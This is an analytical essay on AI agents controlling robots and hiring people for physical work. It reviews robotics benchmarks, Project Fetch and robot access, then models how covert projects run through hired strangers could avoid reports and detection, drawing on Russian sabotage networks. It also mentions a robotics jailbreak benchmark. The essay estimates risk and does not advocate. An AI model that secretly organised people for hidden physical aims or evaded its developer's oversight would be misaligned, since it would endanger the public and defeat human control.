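Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics family has a model for each level. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of putting a watering can into a green bin. The planning model receives the instruction and the camera images, identifies the can and the green bin, and divides the job into steps, such as picking up the can. It passes each step to the VLA, which uses the latest images to send a stream of small movement commands to the arms and hands. The planning model keeps monitoring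 the task and can order another attempt if the can slips out of the robot's fingers.

The planner also has to recognise when a step is finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planning model identified these moments with 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An error of that size hardly matters when a robot is dropping a can in a bin, but it can make the robot overfill a cup of coffee.

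A planner doesn't need a VLA if a developer has written suitable functions, such as one that opens a gripper. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes an earlier Google planner that could call either a VLA or such functions. Google offers its planning models to all developers but its VLAs only to partners. Other VLAs, such as MolmoAct, are free to download.

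Berman and colleagues tested how much the lower level matters. When language models had to steer a simulated robot arm directly in kitchen tasks, the best model succeeded 5.5% of the time. All of them did far better when MolmoAct proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But MolmoAct did even better alone, because the language models overrode good movements. Their supervision helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do alone, and only with some of the models.

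Newer models need less help. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot that had to select the right object. Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it chose the movements from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5, and the testers had to adjust the set-up to allow for the model's delays.

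### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a language model could help people use an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025 the company divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team got a robot dog, a model that costs $16,900 according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*. Each team had to make its dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program the team wrote, and finally with no human steering.

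The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunchtime, so the organisers gave it a hint. Once connected, the other team wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude, but the program showed only occasional still images instead of live video.

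The team with Claude also made mistakes. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off. The team then trained its software to recognise a green ball, which the robot at first couldn't find on green artificial grass. By the end of the day the robot could find the ball and push it around by itself, but not bring it back.

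The experiment involved two teams and lasted one day, so it can't give a precise estimate of Claude's benefit. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it may have worked more slowly than people who had never used it.

In the second phase, Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, June 2026). A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. The model completed five tasks: connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), writing a program to steer the robot, tracking the robot's path and detecting the ball. These took the model an average of 12 minutes and 7 seconds over three trials, compared with 264 minutes for the team with Claude. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed,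 the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the team without it took 361 minutes.

Part of the difference may come from the researcher's cable, since the human teams had spent so much time choosing a way to connect. The model still took only minutes to do work that had taken people hours.

The model still failed to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball but couldn't push the ball back in a controlled way. People with a hand-held controller managed this after some practice, because they saw the ball roll off course and corrected at once. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

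The savings were all in programming. The dog's built-in software handled walking and balance, so the model did not have to learn them. Berman and colleagues later had several models steer the same type of robot around an office, and none completed a loop of the hallway. One steered the robot into a bin it had assessed as out of the way, and the robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

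### 96% in a factory, 61% in a simulation

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action (VLA) model in November 2026. The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the robot succeeded 96% of the time, with one model tracking the job and the new VLA moving the arms and hands.

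Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported how well general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

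Astra succeeded in all 40 scenes across four tasks (playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal), but in only 21 of 60 scenes across the other six. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

The two headline figures don't show that Google's system is better, because the tests had little in common. The factory robot did one job with rigid parts, and its developers had prepared it for that job. According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training had markedly improved the robot's performance, and that moving to the real production line caused only a small drop. The simulated robot did ten different jobs after five practice runs at each, but it had no worn joints or loose cables.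 Google also hasn't disclosed how long the trials took or how many it ran, so a 96% success rate could mean 24 out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000.

Results can differ just as much between tasks on a single robot. With the previous Gemini model and five-fingered hands, Apollo succeeded in 92% of its attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of its attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

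The most relevant test for an agent that needs varied work done may be one by the robotics company XDOF, which repeated each of 16 tasks 30 times on real two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

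### What an outside agent can reach

The people who ran the tests owned all these robots. An agent whose principal has no robot has to use someone else's, and it can usually order a result but can't control the robot itself.

| Machine | How an agent gets it to act | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dog, arm or humanoid | Commands through the maker's programming interface | The owner |
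| Rented humanoid | A contract with a rental firm | The rental firm, often with a technician on site |
| Pavement delivery robot | An order from a shop or delivery app that uses one | The fleet operator, whose staff can step in remotely |
| Delivery drone | An order from a participating shop or app | An operator with permission from the aviation authority |
| Camera drone | The maker's API, or a booking with a pilot | Usually a qualified pilot |
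| Robotaxi | A booking in the operator's or a partner's app | The operator |

Boston Dynamics, Unitree and the drone makers DJI and Skydio publish programming interfaces for their robots and drones. Anyone can read the documentation, but the commands work only on a machine whose owner has granted access. Flying a drone also requires legal permission. Under the ordinary US rules for small drones, a commercial flight needs a certified pilot, who must normally keep the drone in sight.

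Delivery robots are easier to use because the agent needs only an ordinary customer account. Uber Eats and DoorDash assign some orders to robots in certain cities. The robots carry small loads over short distances. Someone at the shop has to load them, and the recipient has to come out and open the lid. In late 2025, Starship had about 2,700 delivery robots and Serve Robotics had about 2,000.

Humanoid rental is most developed in China, where AgiBot launched a rental platform in December 2025. Customers mostly want robots for shows and other events. A technician who comes with the robot can refuse a strange request, as a hired worker can.

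General-purpose robots are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, while IDC, another research firm, estimated nearly 18,000. Many of those robots went to laboratories, schools and entertainment companies, so the figures don't show how many do useful work. Shipments in 2026 are probably higher. By comparison, factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of those repeat a few programmed movements behind a fence, and an outsider can use them only by ordering what the factory makes.

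Planning models can also refuse dangerous instructions. Google DeepMind's new ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), while the robot planner that Google released in July resisted 82%. These refusals protect only robots that take their orders from such a model, because a program that sends commands straight to the motors bypasses it.

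### Will robots soon replace hired hands?

The argument for a quick change rests mainly on the pace of progress. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks across five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of systems built only for robots.

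If general-purpose models keep improving like this, nobody will need to develop special software for each robot. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that agents may soon have access to any robot and any device connected to the internet, and treats slow responses and unreliability as problems that developers can probably solve. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm and some brushes to paint a convincing Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth try. Experts have been too cautious before. One roboticist designed a set of hard household tasks for humanoids, and robots beat the challenge within months. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*).

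Costs are still high, however. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model fully succeeds one time in ten, and Playground calculates that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees. For comparison, the median listing on RentAHuman paid $25. Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, the model would succeed nine times in ten within a year, at about $12 and three minutes per completed task. The projection assumes that each attempt will cost the same as now but fewer will fail. It also extends a three-month trend, much of which comes from two models released within days of each other, and Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has an interest in an active market. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

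A robot's failures matter more when nobody is there to correct them. If the 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz applied to each bracket, and errors were independent, a robot would fill a container of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). Factory staff can correct these mistakes, but an agent that sends a robot to an empty building has nobody to pick up a dropped part.

The sceptics include the roboticist Rodney Brooks. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him from an article by Samuel Greengard: "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The unfolded T-shirt is evidence against that, because a general-purpose model managed it. Greengard's other example, of care homes in Japan that tried out robots, is more convincing today. Staff had to look after both the robots and the patients, and they typically stopped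 using the robots within days.

Robots need people to charge them, clean their cameras, replace worn parts and pick them up when they fall. Unitree's G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a battery. Even large companies with mature machines need people for small tasks. In early 2026, Waymo was paying DoorDash couriers in Atlanta to close robotaxi doors that passengers had left open.

Buying a robot makes more sense for people who need the same work done often. A robot at the price of Project Fetch's dog costs as much as 676 jobs at $25 each, not counting repairs, electricity and model fees. A warehouse might recover that within months if the robot is reliable enough. An agent that wants one shelf assembled would also have to get the robot to the office and find someone to unpack it.

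## Whether work through hired people can scale

Robots are still scarce and expensive, so an agent with a large physical project has to hire people for most of the work. The agents described so far managed small jobs, such as getting one gym assembled or running a shop with a few employees. A larger project may have more tasks, tasks that depend more on each other, or work that lasts months or years. The difficulty of scaling up also depends on whether the project is open, so that workers and authorities can be told its purpose, or covert.

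How tasks depend on one another often matters more than how many there are. Suppose the office manager's company wants a shelf in each of its 100 offices, and each job succeeds 90% of the time. About 90 offices get a shelf, and the agent can hire somebody else for the other ten. A stand at a trade fair, however, might take twenty tasks, including delivering the walls, printing the signs and connecting the electricity. If the electrician doesn't come, the stand can't open, even if the other nineteen tasks are done well.

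### Twenty tasks that must all succeed

If a project needs n tasks to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability pⁿ. With twenty tasks that each have a 90% success rate, that is about 12% (0.9²⁰).

Retries help a lot. If the agent can try each task twice, both attempts fail only 1% of the time. The project then succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and the agent hires 22 people on average instead of 20.

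A covert project also fails if somebody reports it. If each worker has a 2% chance of noticing something odd and telling the platform or the police, the chance that none of 100 workers does so is about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). The table uses the same assumptions for projects of different sizes.

| Tasks | All succeed at the first attempt | All succeed with one retry each | All succeed with two retries each | No report, with one worker per task |
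|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 98% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 13% |

An open project can therefore make up for unreliable workers by paying for more attempts. A covert one can do the same, but every replacement is another person who might report it. With one retry per task, a covert project has about a 53% chance of finishing 20 tasks without being reported, and about a 4% chance of finishing 100.

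Retries work only if the agent notices the failure in time. If photographs reveal only half of the failures, one retry raises each task's success rate from 90% to 94.5%, and a project that needs all twenty of its tasks to succeed has a 32% chance of success. The 90% is an illustration, since the real rate on a marketplace such as RentAHuman is unknown.

### When failures share a cause

These formulas assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Suppose instead that all twenty workers follow the same floor plan, and that only a mistake in the plan can cause a failure. If the plan is right 90% of the time, the stand has a 90% chance of success instead of 12%. But if the plan is wrong, hiring new people to follow it won't help.

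The risk is greater when failures share a cause. If each of the 100 shelves has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the company can expect to redo about ten. If every worker uses the same measurements, and those have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that the company has to redo all 100. A frozen bank card or a closed platform account can also stop every remaining job at once.

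Reports from workers can have a shared cause too. If the same detail makes several people suspicious, their reports cluster, and the chance of no report is higher than 13%. But a news story can make every worker more alert. If it raises each worker's chance of reporting from 2% to 5%, the chance that none of 100 workers reports anything falls to 0.6%. One report can also expose the rest of the project, because the platform can look up everyone else the account has hired.

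A report has no effect if nobody follows it up. If the platform or the police investigate only one report in ten, a project with 100 workers has an 82% chance of avoiding an investigation. How quickly a covert project becomes dangerous therefore depends on how often people file reports and how often those reports are investigated.

### What ride-hailing apps have shown

Software already directs far more people than any of these examples involve. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues called this "algorithmic management" in a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers. The app chooses a driver for each trip, shows the pay and gives the driver a few seconds to accept. It then tracks the driver's phone to the destination and collects a rating from the passenger. A driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to the app.

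Uber has more than eight million drivers and couriers, and it handled about 3.5 billion trips in the third quarter of 2025. Human dispatchers could not have assigned that many trips one by one. So very large numbers of people will take instructions from software, and an agent doesn't need a human manager for every worker.

But ride-hailing resembles the shelves more than the trade fair. If a driver cancels, the app finds another, and nobody else's trip is affected. The trips are also nearly identical, so Uber could improve one set of instructions over billions of trips. An agent that organises a trade fair stand has to write twenty different sets of instructions, most of which it will use only once.

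Uber's software also depends on a large, lawful company. More than 30,000 employees build and maintain the system, deal with accidents and complaints, and negotiate with cities. Many US states require $1 million of liability insurance while a passenger is in the car. The drivers already know how to drive, and in London they also need a private-hire licence.

Such a company also needs the public's tolerance. London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and again in 2019, the second time after finding that unapproved drivers could add their photos to other drivers' accounts and had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and a court gave it a new licence in 2020. An anonymous agent with no company behind it could not have appealed.

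An EU directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026 requires that a person, not an automated system, make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account.

An agent can be a customer of such a company instead of building one. It could order 100 deliveries through a courier platform, which would handle recruitment, insurance and replacements. But the platform can see all 100 orders and stop them by closing one account.

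### Strangers recruited for sabotage

The best evidence on hiring strangers for covert work comes from Europe, where governments accuse Russia of paying people to carry out arson, vandalism and other attacks. Russia denies this. Like AI agents with only digital access, the human recruiters needed strangers to do physical work, and they often never met them.

By several counts, hiring strangers increased the number of Russian attacks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. According to figures from the risk firm Dragonfly, reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026), Russian officers carried out 64% of the incidents it recorded before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024, while the total number of incidents multiplied.

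*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC, counts 151 incidents from February 2022 to February 2026 and identifies 172 perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive. Of the 172, 44 had a criminal record and 11 were under 18.

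In an earlier edition of the study, which ran to July 2025, the perpetrators carried out 89 of 110 plots and the authorities foiled the other 21, according to UNITED24 Media. An 81% completion rate is high for hired strangers, but many of the tasks were simple. The incidents included 27 cases of vandalism and 20 of public disorder, as well as 34 arson and explosive attacks, according to Hvylya. Completed tasks may not have had the intended effect, and plots that collapsed unnoticed would not appear in the data.

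Many of the people involved were caught. The International Institute for Strategic Studies recorded 29 Russia-linked incidents in Poland in the year to September 2026, 16 of which led to arrests, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). If each incident independently had that 55% chance of leading to an arrest, a series of five would have a 98% chance of leading to at least one.

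That rate probably overstates the danger to the perpetrators. Investigators often need to catch somebody before they can link an incident to Russia, so unsolved cases tend to drop out of the count. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but ICCT notes that they rarely identify the perpetrators. The ICCT data also seems to leave out some of the people involved. About 90% of the known perpetrators acted with at least one other person, so 151 incidents should involve many more than 172 people, even if some took part in several.

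Arrest figures also include people who haven't been convicted. The Record's *Poland says more than 30 suspects face trial over pro-Russian sabotage* reports that Poland had detained 32 people over alleged sabotage and arson since the invasion. One had been convicted, and the others were awaiting trial.

Workers who don't know whom they are working for can still lead investigators to the organiser. In March 2024, several young men set fire to a warehouse in London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. They didn't know that the job came from Russia, according to *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026). Police still traced the plot to Dylan Earl, the 20-year-old who had organised it in Britain. A court sentenced him to 17 years in prison, but the people above him stayed out of reach of the police.

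Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that using hired strangers also made the operations less competent and less secret. Russia seems to have responded by looking for better recruits. In May 2026, Poland's internal security agency said that Russia had relied mainly on one-time online recruits in 2023 but had since put more emphasis on cells drawn from organised crime, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). The agency also said that Russia preferred people with military or police experience.

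This shift is far from complete. The IISS still considers unskilled recruits by far the largest group, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). More than a third of the 145 such recruits studied in Schuurman's *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (2026) took part in several operations, so the word "disposable", which officials often use for them, is partly misleading. An organiser has a good reason to rehire someone, since a person who has already done one job is a safer choice than a stranger.

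### Many incidents, no large result

The arrests evidently haven't deterred the people directing the campaign, which has continued to grow. According to The Insider, the IISS found that sabotage rose 16% in the year to September 2026. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14, and incidents with explosive devices rose from four to 11.

One reason is that the attacks don't depend on one another, so when police foil one, the others can go ahead. In terms of the model, this is closer to 100 shelves than to a trade fair stand. Even a failed attack can be useful to Russia because it frightens people and ties up investigators, as Kinga Redlowska of the Royal United Services Institute argues in the institute's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026). The head of one large European intelligence service said that Russian interference now takes up as much of the agency's time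 as terrorism, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The IISS concludes that sabotage has not achieved its larger goal, since it has neither significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine nor made European governments abandon their support. Those governments raised defence spending by around 12% in 2024 and again in 2025. The record therefore supports the view that remotely hired strangers can cause repeated damage, but it contains no example of them completing a long project in which each step depended on the last.

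Researchers disagree about the size of the campaign. *White Paper on Russian Acts of Sabotage and Subversion* (Bryjka, Dyner and Kozioł, 2026) compares several counts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies confirmed 52 incidents up to March 2025, and Leiden University found 63 between 2022 and 2024, whereas ICCT and GLOBSEC found 151 over a longer period. The studies also differ in what they include and how much proof they require. These differences also explain why Dragonfly reported a 62% increase in hybrid attacks while the IISS recorded fewer Russia-linked operations overall.

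Responsible Statecraft's *Evidence of a Russian 'hybrid war' in Europe is vanishingly thin* (2026) rejects the broader claim of a Russian campaign. Attribution is a weakness of these datasets, because much of the evidence is secret and some fires attributed to Russia may have been ordinary crimes. That would make the campaign smaller than it appears, but it would not change what happened in cases such as the London warehouse, where a court examined the evidence.

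### Open projects

A lawful project run openly avoids the problems that secrecy causes. The agent can tell workers what they are building, ask for references and, through its principal's company, sign contracts and sue suppliers. A worker who finds the job odd and calls the police doesn't threaten the project, because the police will find a company lawfully building a trade fair stand.

The main limits are money and management. If each shelf costs 80 euros and the agent has to pay for failed jobs too, 100 good shelves take about 111 attempts and cost roughly 8,900 euros. That is more than the 8,000 euros they would cost if every job succeeded, but a company with 100 offices could easily afford it.

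Managing people becomes harder the more their tasks depend on each other. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks pointed out that ten people can form 45 pairs who may have to coordinate, while 100 people can form 4,950. An agent can reduce the number of conversations by passing on every message itself, but then the electrician will hear that the walls have moved only if the agent realises the electrician needs to know. The Stockholm café's agent booked a party of 150 people without telling the staff, and an agent could make the same mistake at many points while organising a trade fair stand.

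Two competitions run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrate the difference. In 2009, DARPA placed ten red balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to find them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited almost 4,400 people online, mostly strangers, and won in under nine hours. Each sighting was useful on its own, and the team could check it against others to filter out false reports.

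In 2011 DARPA asked teams to reassemble shredded documents. A group at the University of California, San Diego let the public work on the pieces together, and a few hostile participants pulled apart what others had assembled. False reports in the balloon search had only taken time to check, but here the group had to repair the damage. It lost momentum and didn't win.

Large companies usually pay a main contractor to run such projects rather than hiring hundreds of strangers directly. The contractor chooses the electricians and carpenters, coordinates them and is responsible for delays. An agent with enough money could do the same for the trade fair stand, placing one order instead of twenty. This is probably the easiest way for an agent to organise something big, but the contractor would then do most of the managing. The contractor would also want to know who the client is, what they want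 to build and who will pay.

### Covert projects

Secrecy takes away most of these advantages. The organiser of a covert project can't advertise its purpose, go to court if cheated, or use a main contractor, who would see too much of the plan. The organiser therefore has to coordinate the work and check the results without explaining what the work is for, which makes misunderstandings more likely.

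Some secret projects are legal. Companies hide new products, and film crews use false titles. But they can rely on employees who have contracts and careers to protect, and a leak would spoil a surprise without sending anyone to prison.

Using three large conspiracies that were exposed, including surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated in 2016 that each insider has about a four in a million chance per year of revealing the secret. At that rate, 100 insiders would have a 99.6% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. The estimate is deliberately favourable to the conspirators, and it is based mostly on people with careers in the institutions involved. A stranger hired for an afternoon has far less reason to stay silent, but also knows much less.

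Whether a covert project stays secret depends almost entirely on how likely each worker is to report it. For a 90% chance that none of 100 workers reports it, the risk per worker has to be about one in a thousand. For 1,000 workers, it has to be about one in ten thousand. In a long project, workers also have to stay silent after they have been paid, and investigators have more time to compare payments, messages and complaints.

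A project can be discovered even if no worker reports it. Neighbours notice deliveries, banks look for unusual payments, and the police may arrest a worker for something unrelated. These risks grow with the number of people and places involved.

### Would a more capable agent do better?

People who expect AI systems to gain physical power quickly can reply that these figures apply to clumsy organisers, and that a more capable agent would write clearer instructions, spot more failures and need fewer people. In the model, if each task succeeds 99% of the time instead of 90%, the twenty-task project succeeds 82% of the time without any retries. An agent that runs in many copies could also give every worker its full attention, which few human managers can do.

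This is a strong reply for open projects. Most of their obstacles are mistakes in planning and checking, and models have been improving at both. For instance, the AI Village's newer agents planned their second event much better than the first. A capable agent with a budget, a company behind it and a legal purpose may well be able to organise projects with hundreds of workers.

The reply is weaker for covert projects but still has some force. A better agent might arouse less suspicion, and someone who sees only an ordinary errand has little to report. The agent can't be arrested, so it may accept the arrest of its workers as readily as the organisers of the sabotage apparently did. The arrests in Europe also don't show how well a careful organiser could protect its recruits, because those organisers apparently considered theirs disposable and had little reason to protect them.

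However, planning can't remove the evidence that other people hold. The bank has the payment records, the platform has the messages, and the worker remembers the job. If the agent runs on a company's servers, its developer may be able to read its plans too, a risk that a human organiser doesn't face. Investigators can also use AI, for example to find connections between thousands of small reports that nobody had time to read before.

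Russia's intelligence services had experienced planners, money and a safe base abroad, but according to the Polish agency they still shifted towards recruiting people with training and criminal connections. More capable AI agents might likewise look for a few reliable helpers instead of hundreds of strangers. Gaining those people's trust would take longer than posting a job.
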